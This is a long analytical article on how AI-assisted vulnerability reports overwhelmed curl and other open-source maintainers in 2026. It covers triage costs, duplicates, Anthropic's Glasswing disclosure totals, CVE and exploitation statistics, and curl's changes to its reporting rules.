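Shorter reports would mean more work for the people who send them. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the Linux desktop GNOME, argues against demanding rewrites. He writes that somebody with 100 findings would need months to put them all into their own words, and would more likely move on or publish them elsewhere. Stenberg asks only for a brief first paragraph written by a human. Catanzaro agrees that most AI reports are now pretty good, but says that fake stack traces (lists of the functions a program was running when it crashed) are still "not uncommon". GNOME's maintainers still have to check the evidence as well as read the text.

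The team also has to decide whether a real fault is a vulnerability. According to the kernel's new documentation, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most of the bugs that people send to its security team are regular bugs. At curl, one kind of fault that is hard to judge is a strange combination of options that goes wrong every time. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, points out that any programmer who tried it would notice at once, so hardly any finished application could contain it. That is a good reason to reject the report, but to reach it a maintainer has to think about how people use the library, and a working demonstration of the fault doesn't help with that.

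Maintainers do all this partly because they feel they owe it to the reporter. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, taught new members that they could ignore any feedback except vulnerability reports. Reporters offered rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready, so the team owed them a prompt answer and credit. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that this arrangement no longer holds because maintainers and attackers can run the same models themselves, and that the scarce resource is now judgement about which findings are real. If he is right, teams could save some time by no longer keeping every reporter updated, but they would still have to judge the findings.

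### Advisories and backports

Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability. The paperwork takes longer. In his letter of 13 September 2026, he describes a week in which he cleared the HackerOne inbox, assigned 13 CVE numbers and wrote 13 advisories before "the next wave hit" and he had half a dozen new reports to assess.

Each fix also has to go into whichever of the three older "Rock-solid" branches contain the flaw. According to his letter of 23 August 2026, he spent a week on 93 such backports (36 for each of two branches and 21 for the third), with a little help from a colleague. In October he needed 55 patches for the 24 vulnerabilities in curl 8.23.0, in a release cycle two weeks shorter than normal. The count for the December release so far is 43 patches for 19 vulnerabilities. Both releases average about 2.3 backports per vulnerability rather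 than three, presumably because some flaws are newer than the oldest branches.

Stenberg wrote in December that releases had become more work mainly because of these backports. But curl makes them only for paying customers. A volunteer project that fixes only its newest version avoids this work or leaves it to Linux distributions. So although backports take up part of Stenberg's week, they are a poor measure of how much work a report takes in other projects.

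### Duplicates

Maintainers also have to check whether each new report describes the same flaw as an older one in different words. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Torvalds's complaint in May that kernel developers "spend all their time just forwarding things to the right people" or explaining that a fix already exists. Tom's Hardware notes that because the kernel's security list is private, people reporting bugs can't look up what others have already sent.

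Two companies have tested how often AI scanners find the same flaws, and their results seem to contradict him. Echo ran three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai, on the same code from three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and unreachable code, 121 distinct issues remained. Only one appeared in all three models' results, and 100 came from a single model. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a similar test on a 50,000-line program, in which only three of 59 findings came from all three scanners. When one scanner was run three times on identical code, only six of its about 35 findings appeared every time.

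The number of people scanning probably explains this. Suppose each scan has a one in ten chance of finding a particular flaw. If two people each run a scan, the chance that both find it is 1%. If fifty people do, the chance that at least two find it is about 97%, and on average five will. A popular project can therefore receive many duplicate reports even if any two scanners rarely find the same flaw, while a small project that only two people scan would receive almost none.

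Newly published fixes make the overlap worse. At curl, as at Django, each new set of CVEs prompts a search for similar mistakes, which helps bring in the next batch of vulnerabilities. Stenberg describes the people searching curl as "an army of AI-using researchers", and they all look in the same few places in the same few days.

### How many hours

The available figures are estimates, and they cover different things.

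| Source | Time per report | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stenberg, July 2025 | 1.5 to 12 hours in total (three or four people, half an hour to three hours each) | mostly bad reports |
| Stenberg, September 2025 | hours to several days | assessment, usually by several people |
| Robinson, March 2026 | 2 to 8 hours | a hypothetical report |
| A reader of Stenberg's blog, May 2026 | 30 to 90 minutes | review and triage |
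| Stenberg, October 2026 | "hours to days" | each issue |

Stenberg gave much the same estimate in September 2025 and October 2026, so by his account the main change was in the number of reports. His "days" probably include time spent waiting for replies.

The range of two to eight hours comes from a hypothetical by Robinson of OpenSSF, who told Axios that "if it takes" a maintainer that long, in unbudgeted time, it becomes burdensome. He was also talking about AI reports that lacked detail, some time before most AI reports were correct, so the range may not apply to correct reports.

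In May, Stenberg usually worked about 50 hours a week, spent almost all his days on vulnerability reports, and received slightly more than one a day. At seven or eight reports a week, that is roughly six or seven hours each, near the top of Robinson's range. This rough estimate includes time spent on patches and advisories for confirmed vulnerabilities but excludes his colleagues' time.

But the time per report varies. In the October rush, Stenberg spent most of a week on reports arriving at about ten a day. Four days at that rate would bring 40 reports, and even a 60-hour week would leave him an hour and a half for each. Either he dismissed many of them quickly or a good number had to wait. In November, the team sorted nearly all of Anthropic's 45 findings in about nine days. That would have taken 90 hours at two hours each, but 360 at eight hours each, which is hardly plausible for six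 people who mostly have other jobs.

Robinson's range of two to eight hours per report still gives an idea of the scale. At one report every 20 hours, curl gets 1.2 reports a day, which would take 2.4 to 9.6 hours to triage every day, weekends included. That is 17 to 67 hours a week, from a part-time job to more than one person can do. A project that gets ten reports a day would need 20 to 80 hours of triage daily, or three to ten people working eight hours a day without a day off.

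### When reports arrive faster than the team can finish them

Imagine a team that can spend 40 hours a week on reports and needs six hours for each. It finishes 6.7 reports a week. If 8.4 arrive, which is the April rate, the backlog grows by 1.7 a week. More generally, the backlog after *t* weeks is

*B* = *B*₀ + (*a* − *c*) × *t*

where *B*₀ is the backlog at the start, *a* is the number of reports that arrive each week and *c* is the number the team can finish. In this example, 14 reports are waiting after an eight-week release cycle and about 90 after a year. The backlog keeps growing for as long as *a* is larger than *c*, because people don't stop sending reports when the queue gets long. The shortfall in the example is only about ten hours of work a week.

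A team that can just about keep up also gets backlogs, because reports come in bursts. Near the team's limit, even a small increase in load adds many open reports. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and the time each case takes both vary at random, a team that is busy 80% of the time has four reports open on average. At 90% it has nine, and at 95% it has 19.

Stenberg's letters suggest that curl has worked close to its limit but not permanently beyond it. He briefly emptied the inbox in September. The team has kept the queue in check by working longer, rejecting more and postponing what could wait, so the formula describes what would happen if nobody reacted. In *The pressure*, Stenberg describes the strain of having to react. He writes that if the team doesn't deal with reports about as fast as they arrive, the list of possible security problems outside its control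 "takes a mental toll".

### The $128,000 review

Stenberg's October slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000.

Contrast estimated that reviewing the 3,560 findings "would" cost about $128,000, or about 400 times the price of the scan. It assumed half an hour per finding, which it considers conservative, and a rate of $72 an hour, which comes to 1,780 hours and $128,160. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that triage "cost around $128,000", as if somebody had done the review.

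The example is also a poor match for curl's situation, because Contrast found that the vast majority of the findings were false alarms. One supposedly critical finding was that attackers could tamper with a database query, although the only text the program inserted into the query was a fixed name in its own code. Most of the $128,000 is therefore the cost of false alarms, whereas Stenberg's complaint in 2026 is about reports that are largely correct. The scan was also deliberately basic. Contrast estimated from a partial scan that a more careful version, with several specialised AI agents, would need far less triage but cost between $43,000 and $107,000 to run.

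In its marketing, Contrast Security scales the triage bill up to $6.4 million for a company with 50 code repositories. Contrast sells a rival approach, which watches applications while they run, and recommends it at the end of the post. The basic point still holds, because paying people to judge possible flaws is still expensive even though finding them has become cheap.

If reports kept arriving at the April rate and took two to eight hours each, triage at the same hourly rate would cost curl between $63,000 and $252,000 a year, assuming the project had to pay for all of it. The upper figure is nearly twice what its donation account held in May.

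### Health and other work

Stenberg had worked full-time on curl since 2019, usually 50 hours a week, including a few late at night, every day of the week. When he published *The pressure* on 26 May, he was working more than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Friends were asking how he coped. He was worried about his teammates and thought he might soon have to work less.

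He called the pressure "primarily mental", because the team could in theory ignore the reports but doesn't, since its members feel responsible for software that runs nearly everywhere. By October he was writing that all the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded". He gives the only detailed account, so it is hard to know how evenly the strain falls on the six.

The reports also delayed other work. When curl stopped accepting new features ahead of the June release, Stenberg apologised to the project's mailing list for not having merged more of the pending pull requests (code changes proposed by contributors). In his letter of 5 June 2026, he blamed the load of security reports. In July, when curl accepted no security reports, Stenberg and the others went back to those pull requests and to code they had neglected. That work resumed as soon as the reports stopped, which is good evidence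 that the reports had been displacing it. But development never stopped entirely. The September release contained 302 bug fixes and experimental support for signing web requests, although the July break gave the team extra time for both.

Some of the load came from public speaking. Stenberg gave 23 talks in 2026, many about the flood, and wrote in June that he had taken on too many. Daniel Gustafsson stepped down from the security team in the autumn, but Stenberg mentions no reason, so there are no grounds for attributing the departure to the flood.

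### What AI has made easier

In the same slides, Stenberg credits AI tools with building reproducers and generating patches and test cases. A reproducer saves the most time at the start, when the team might once have spent an evening trying to trigger the problem. It can't show whether the problem would affect any real application, the question that starts the long arguments.

AI tools can write patches, but the reports rarely include them. When reporters do send a fix, Catanzaro points out, the same overworked people have to review it as well. Since curl moved its less serious reports to GitHub, volunteers have been picking them up and submitting fixes, so Stenberg now spends more of his time reviewing other people's code. He thinks this is good overall. He also finds it much easier to turn a rejected vulnerability report into a normal bug, because it is already in the right place.

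The label on a finding affects how much work it takes to handle. Aisle labelled its 160 September findings as ordinary bugs, so Stenberg and his colleagues could work through them with "no rush". If Aisle had reported them as vulnerabilities, the team would have had to assess all 160 promptly and explain every rejection.

Contrast tried using AI to sort the findings, with discouraging results. When Claude reviewed 523 of its own findings, it confirmed 1.1% and classed 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9%. Contrast's engineers then checked what was left and judged half of it to be false positives. The company has an interest in that result, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

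The sender can also sort the findings before reporting them. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, or about 16 per project (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

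## Discovery and patching across the software industry

On 3 April 2026, Willison quoted Stenberg's remarks about the end of the "slop tsunami". Over the next eleven days, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced an AI model for security work that ordinary customers could not use. The timing does not establish that these models caused the flood of reports.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, the programme that controls access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of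 output (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). The company had no plans to release the model to the general public.

It claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave three examples that the maintainers had already fixed:

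- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without noticing anything wrong.
- In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

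Anthropic has since widened access. On 6 October it announced three tiers that qualifying security professionals can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

On 14 April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests. Ordinary models often decline security questions because attackers could ask them too. GPT-5.4-Cyber can also examine a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes an identity verification programme that the company was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only the programme's highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with a limited number of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 7 May, also as a limited preview, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access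 for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

OpenAI lists no vulnerabilities that GPT-5.4-Cyber found. The only large figure in its announcement, more than 3,000 fixed vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, is for its scanner, Codex Security.

### Why these models did not start the flood

The flood began before both announcements. Reports had surged at curl by December 2025, at the Linux kernel by January 2026 and at Node.js in February. By 24 April, the "avalanche" at curl had been going on for weeks, and Stenberg was still waiting for access to Mythos. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody else had used it on curl's code either.

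Anthropic and many of its partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, so some of the good reports in March may have come from it, but there can't have been many. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the company's first public count to a security mailing list. It had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects by 22 May. That is an average of fewer than six per project, about what the kernel's list received in a day. In mid-April VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, found only 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing. Partners may have reported more under their own names.

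Models that anyone could use explain the change from slop to good reports better than Mythos alone does. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test of how well models find vulnerabilities. Models found under 20% of the test's vulnerabilities at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Anthropic itself credits this general progress for the change, rather than Mythos alone. OpenAI had also offered free scans to more than 1,000 open-source projects by mid-April. Stenberg wrote in May that "all modern AI models are good at this now."

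In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than the public models, and complains that the press repeated Anthropic's claim until it became common wisdom. Mozilla's experience with its browser, Firefox, suggests otherwise. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. This comparison is better than most because it involves one organisation and nearly the same code. But Anthropic, which reports it, doesn't mention how much time Mozilla spent on each search.

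The publicity may have added to the flood even where nobody used the models. Anthropic wrote in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its programme had spurred many other organisations to scan their code with public models. Aisle credits Stenberg's 11 May post about the disappointing Mythos scan with setting off a wave of research on curl. However, the confirmed vulnerabilities show no immediate wave. By late May the team had confirmed twelve of the 18 it would publish in June, so only six came in the second half of that release cycle. The post could have prolonged the flood, but the flood had started at least two months earlier.

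### What Anthropic's ledger counts

Anthropic itself scans open-source projects with its models and publishes running totals, which makes its Glasswing project the best-documented case of how much faster people find flaws than fix them. The company and critics interpret those totals very differently.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck presents the critics' view. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 37,966 findings with 217 fixes and calls the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) covered this review for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adding that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers.

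On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) breaks the findings down by stage. These are the totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 5,087 |
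| Maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude found, before anyone has checked it. Roughly 28,000 candidates, most of the total, had gone to neither a security firm nor a maintainer. The six security firms Anthropic hired had judged 6,009 findings real, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were flaws that others had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is also holding back confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. A large part of the gap between discovery and patching therefore arises before any maintainer is involved.

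The 217 findings marked fixed and the 4,866 marked disclosed come from a separate ledger with 7,349 entries. The other entries are 193 findings that Anthropic hasn't reported yet, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Each entry contains a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can compute the hash again and check that the company hasn't changed them. Until then, outsiders can see whether Anthropic has reported the flaw and how severe it is supposed to be, but not what it is or which project it affects.

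"Disclosed" means only that somebody has sent the maintainers a report. The 217 and the 4,866 add up to 5,083, close to the dashboard's total of 5,087, and nobody had independently checked 3,225 of those. Poireault describes the fixed, disclosed and unreported entries as validated vulnerabilities, which is wrong for most of them. The 4,866 are 92% of these entries and 13% of all the candidates, but he gives them as almost 13% of the entries.

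The meaning of "fixed" is less clear, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the glossary for both pages, has no entry for it. The glossary does have an entry for "patched upstream", which covers the 629 flaws that maintainers have patched since receiving the report, whether or not they replied. In *Glasswing*, a German article that checked VulnCheck's review against the dashboard, Cornelißen (2026) treats the 217 as a subset of the 629. Anthropic normally waits a while after a patch before publishing the details, so a patched flaw may stay marked as disclosed until then.

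This matters for VulnCheck's most damaging claim, that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September. In an earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noted that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger had 202 marked fixed. By November the dashboard figure had risen by 208. Maintainers have patched about 100 of the reported flaws a month since Anthropic's first count of 97 in May, with no sign of a stall.

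Garrity also misread the number of duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 in those two months. The glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so Claude had found the same bugs more than once and the company hadn't noticed. Garrity took the increase as proof of his warning that other people would find the flaws while Anthropic held them back.

Maintainers have less reason than Anthropic to be relieved by this. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. In November, it gave the figure as 3,225, explaining that it had stopped counting many reports after finding that they duplicated others, and had withdrawn some more. Maintainers had presumably already received well over a thousand reports that should never have been sent.

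VulnCheck is right about the main point, though, because 629 patches for 5,087 reports is only 12%. In May, when the share was 6%, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90 days it gives maintainers before publishing. It was probably missing some patches, since projects often fix a flaw without announcing it. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

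The first reason no longer applies, because every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May was past the 90 days on 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, they would cover only 39% of the 1,596. Nobody can tell how much the second reason explains. That leaves the third, which Anthropic called "a genuine problem" at the time. Anthropic also said that a severe bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include bugs that somebody has patched.

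### How many of the findings are real and how many are severe

Anthropic states that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that the security firms reviewed, a sixth of all candidates, were true positives. VulnCheck doubts this because of all the duplicates and withdrawals, but a finding counts as valid here if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. This is close to the weaker sense of "valid", so the rate is compatible with curl's verdict that most findings in its November batch from OSS Scanner were real faults but few were vulnerabilities.

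Claude and maintainers also disagree about severity. In September, Garrity compared the ledger entries that both had graded. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms agree with Claude much more often, and gave exactly the same grade as Claude to 88% of a different, larger set of 1,868 reported findings. Anthropic attributes the gap with maintainers to projects having their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't know. That is probably true, since curl's rules would class many textbook vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. But it also means that agreement between Claude and a hired firm doesn't reliably predict what a maintainer will decide.

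The firms agreed with Claude's severity ratings less often in May. Of 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical, they judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Agreement is probably higher in the November set because it contains only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes severe findings when it reports.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from 1 January 2027 the company will publish high and critical flaws after 30 days instead of 90, and all others after 45. Anthropic argues that a flaw no longer stays secret for three months, because another model will increasingly often find it too. Reports from OSS Scanner that no human has reviewed are exempt. Anthropic promises to include patches where possible and to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch. It also admits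 that some severe flaws have passed the 90-day limit unpublished, and it has given those projects another 30 days. The shorter limits will therefore change little unless Anthropic enforces them more strictly than it has enforced the old one.

### Companies that fix their own code

Firms with paid security staff have patched far more. Mozilla fixed its 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. According to Anthropic's May update, a Palo Alto Networks release had over five times the usual number of patches.

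According to the same update, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and suggests fixes. They used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them over several months. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maintainers agree on when to publish.

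The comparison is somewhat biased in the companies' favor. Anthropic doesn't say how severe the 2,100 flaws were, and there is no public list of them. A trivial patch counts if a customer accepts it from the tool, but a trivial report doesn't count if a maintainer closes it as "not a vulnerability". Glasswing's partners had also found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in their first month, and the update doesn't include how many of those they had fixed, so they might have a backlog too.

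Still, the difference is too large to be an artifact of counting. Firefox, which is open source but has maintainers paid by Mozilla, shows that the difference depends more on staff than on whether the code is open. Anthropic seems to accept this too, since its *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot.

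Careful reporting may also help. Patrick Cornelißen, who wrote the German article, runs a small AI scanning service that has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects. He says the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. His average of eight findings per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports per project can't explain the difference. Cornelißen credits checking every finding and sending evidence that the maintainers can reproduce. He is describing his own product, and he may have picked projects whose maintainers had time. But Anthropic sent most of its reports without an outside review, which must have taken up somebody's time.

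### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

The number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, by VulnCheck's count. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with the tracking site CVE.ICU, which listed 97,664 the next morning and 48,150 for all of 2025. By CVE.ICU's figures, the daily average rose from 132 in 2025 to 308 in 2026.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck believes that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority" of what the company is seeing. The timing fits, but the credits in CVE records cannot confirm it. By the middle of the year, VulnCheck had identified 1,061 CVEs that people had found with AI tools. Even if all of them were published in those six months, they would make up about 3% of the total. Many finders don't mention their tools, so the true share must be higher by an unknown amount. Some of the growth also has nothing to do with discovery, because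 more organisations now issue their own CVE numbers, as the OpenJS Foundation has since 2025, and they may number flaws that previously got none.

Glasswing's visible contribution is small. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5%, to Anthropic. That count excludes bugs that partners found in their own products and published without naming the model, so Microsoft's October fixes, for example, could include an unknown number of Mythos findings.

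### How many of them attackers use

A vulnerability does harm only if someone exploits it, and few are ever exploited. VulnCheck keeps a list of those with evidence of real attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 added to the list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. In November, Cornelißen reported that the share was still around 1.4%.

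Even if attackers exploit a steady share of vulnerabilities, the number they exploit grows with the total. Suppose they exploit 1.4% of 50,000 vulnerabilities in one year and 1.4% of 100,000 in the next. The number exploited rises from 700 to 1,400, and a company that uses a typical mix of software has about twice as many urgent updates to install. It also has to pick them out from twice as many updates that could safely wait.

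The share fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025, when the list grew by 432, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation*. So the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 15%, much less than the number of CVEs. But if the share was still 1.4% in mid-November, the year's total would be about 1,400, with some 900 of those dating from after June, which would be a sharp acceleration. VulnCheck doesn't appear to have published such a count, and the November figure may just repeat the one from the summer.

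Two other companies also find that exploitation is growing more slowly than disclosure. Rapid7 (2026), a security firm, found this by comparing the second quarter with the same months of 2025. Google's threat researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

| Source | Period | Vulnerabilities published | Newly exploited |
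|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | first half of 2026, against first half of 2025 | up roughly 55% | up 15% |
| Rapid7 | second quarter of 2026, against second quarter of 2025 | high and critical ones doubled to 8,539 | up by as much as 40% |
| Google, in Greig | January to August 2026, against 2025 | from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August | up 67% per month |

The three companies count different things, and all sell protection against attacks. They all report that more vulnerabilities are being exploited than a year ago, but their estimates of the increase vary widely.

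The time from disclosure to attack is getting shorter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) gives VulnCheck's median as 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is more informative:

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
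| On or before the day the CVE came out | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

Attackers exploited nearly as many vulnerabilities within a month of publication in half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Attacks on unpublished flaws fell slightly, from about 21 a month to 19. Those attacks should have increased if criminals were using AI mainly to discover unknown flaws.

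Google's researchers similarly attribute the rise to fast attacks on vulnerabilities that already have a patch. Anyone who compares the versions of a program before and after a patch can find the flaw and work out how to attack people who haven't updated. The researchers think attackers may be using AI to automate this comparison.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the increase in new CVEs, which would make the typical exploited vulnerability younger even if attackers worked no faster than before. In 2025, attackers exploited about 1.7 of every thousand CVEs within their first month. In the first half of 2026, they exploited about 2.1 per thousand, if the total is calculated from VulnCheck's 1.4%. The rate rose by about a quarter, while the monthly number of such attacks rose by almost 90%, so most of the increase in attacks seems to come from the larger number of new CVEs.

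Patching only partly protects users of open-source projects, because the fixes are public and users take time to install them. Those users will also have less time under Anthropic's new policy, which from January cuts the wait between a patch and the publication of full technical details from 45 days to 30.

Attackers don't appear to favor vulnerabilities found with AI. By mid-year, VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities it knew of (1.3%), nearly the same share as for all CVEs. For those traced to Anthropic, the figure was two of 442 by November. One of the two, in the blog and newsletter software Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity takes the low figure as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. It could equally mean that maintainers patched the flaws before attackers got to them, which was the purpose of Glasswing. It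 is also early to judge, because 30% of the vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than a year.

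## What happened when projects changed their reporting rules

curl's team changed its rules for vulnerability reports five times in 2026. It stopped paying for them and moved to another platform, moved back a month later, closed for all of July, made most reports public, and raised its standard for the lowest severity grade. Other projects changed their rules too. Each change is a rough test of what drives the flood and what relieves it. None was a controlled test, because AI models improved throughout the year and teams often changed two things at once.

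### The end of curl's bounty

curl had run its bounty with HackerOne since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg described closing it as "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". According to Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*, he hoped to remove some of the incentive to send in nonsense. Joshua Rogers, who had found many real faults in curl with AI, thought it was a great idea. The project's own notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blames the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The team also refuses to help anyone get a reward for a curl flaw from another source.

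The number of reports fell sharply, but not for long. curl averaged nine reports a week in the three December weeks for which Stenberg gave counts. In February it received about two a week. By mid-April it was getting more than eight a week again, although it still wasn't paying anybody for them.

This pattern suggests that the platform mattered more than the money. In February, reporters had neither a bounty nor HackerOne. In March they got HackerOne back but not the bounty, and the reports resumed at once. If most people had stayed away because of the money, the number of reports should have stayed low. But the totals are also consistent with the bounty hunters leaving for good and people with better tools and other motives taking their place.

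The effect on fabricated reports is even harder to isolate. They vanished from curl after the payments stopped, but AI tools improved in the same weeks.

The test shows that a project can get good reports without paying for them. People reporting through the bounty found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years. From April to October 2026, curl published 59 without paying for any, and 19 more were pending in early December. But reporters had other rewards. Aisle found 30 of the 59 and used them to advertise its product. A less famous project could offer a company much less publicity.

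Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake and listed the practical reasons it failed. GitHub emailed the full text of each report, and the team couldn't turn this off, so secret details could leak. The team also couldn't publish rejected reports or discuss a report without the reporter seeing the discussion. GitHub had no labels for marking slop, so the team couldn't keep statistics. Taking reports by email would have been worse, because the team would have lost track of which ones were still open.

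### A month without reports

In July, the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports. It asked people on its HackerOne page to come back in August, and it had already stopped answering reports sent by email. Stenberg recalls in *What the bliss taught us*, his post about the month, that one report reached his private address anyway and that he ignored it.

This test is easier to interpret than the others because it can be compared with projects that didn't close. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, which kept accepting reports that month, and their reports didn't really slow down. So curl's maintainers got a rest because of the closure, not because the summer was quiet. Stenberg writes that all of them felt relieved within a few days.

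Before the break, the team learned that the CVE programme requires organisations that assign their own CVE numbers to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg answered that curl could still close, because the organisation above it in the programme could assign numbers in an emergency. No emergency assignment was needed during the break.

Paying customers kept their support during the break. Stenberg thought this might persuade some worried companies to buy a contract, but none did, and he concluded that commercial users weren't worried either. They may not have heard about the break, though. Many companies don't know where they use curl, so they would have little reason to worry about a break in curl's security work.

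Stenberg also expected people to save up their reports and send them in August, with more duplicates than usual. There is no published count for August, but on August 24 only three vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release, compared with 18 in the June release. The heavy load returned in September and peaked in October. New scans and searches for mistakes similar to the published ones explain that later load better than reports held over from July do.

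It is unknown whether the July closure harmed users. Stenberg wrote in August that it would surprise him if attackers had gained an edge. But the HTTP/2 flaw that Luna Tong reported in September was in every copy of the current version throughout July. As far as anyone knows, nobody had found it by then, but a team that closes for a month risks that someone will find such a flaw and have to either hold on to it until the team reopens or publish it without a fix.

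Several other projects took breaks after hearing about curl's July pause. Stenberg called the pause "possibly our best project decision in a long while" and thinks the team will do it again.

### Public reports from 26 October

After the October rush, the curl team tried to spread the work over more people. Since 26 October, it has asked reporters to file flaws they think are LOW or MEDIUM severity in the project's public issue tracker. HIGH and CRITICAL flaws stay private on HackerOne. Reporters who are unsure of the severity can start there. If the team judges the flaw to be below HIGH, it closes the private report, publishes it and asks the reporter to file it again in the tracker.

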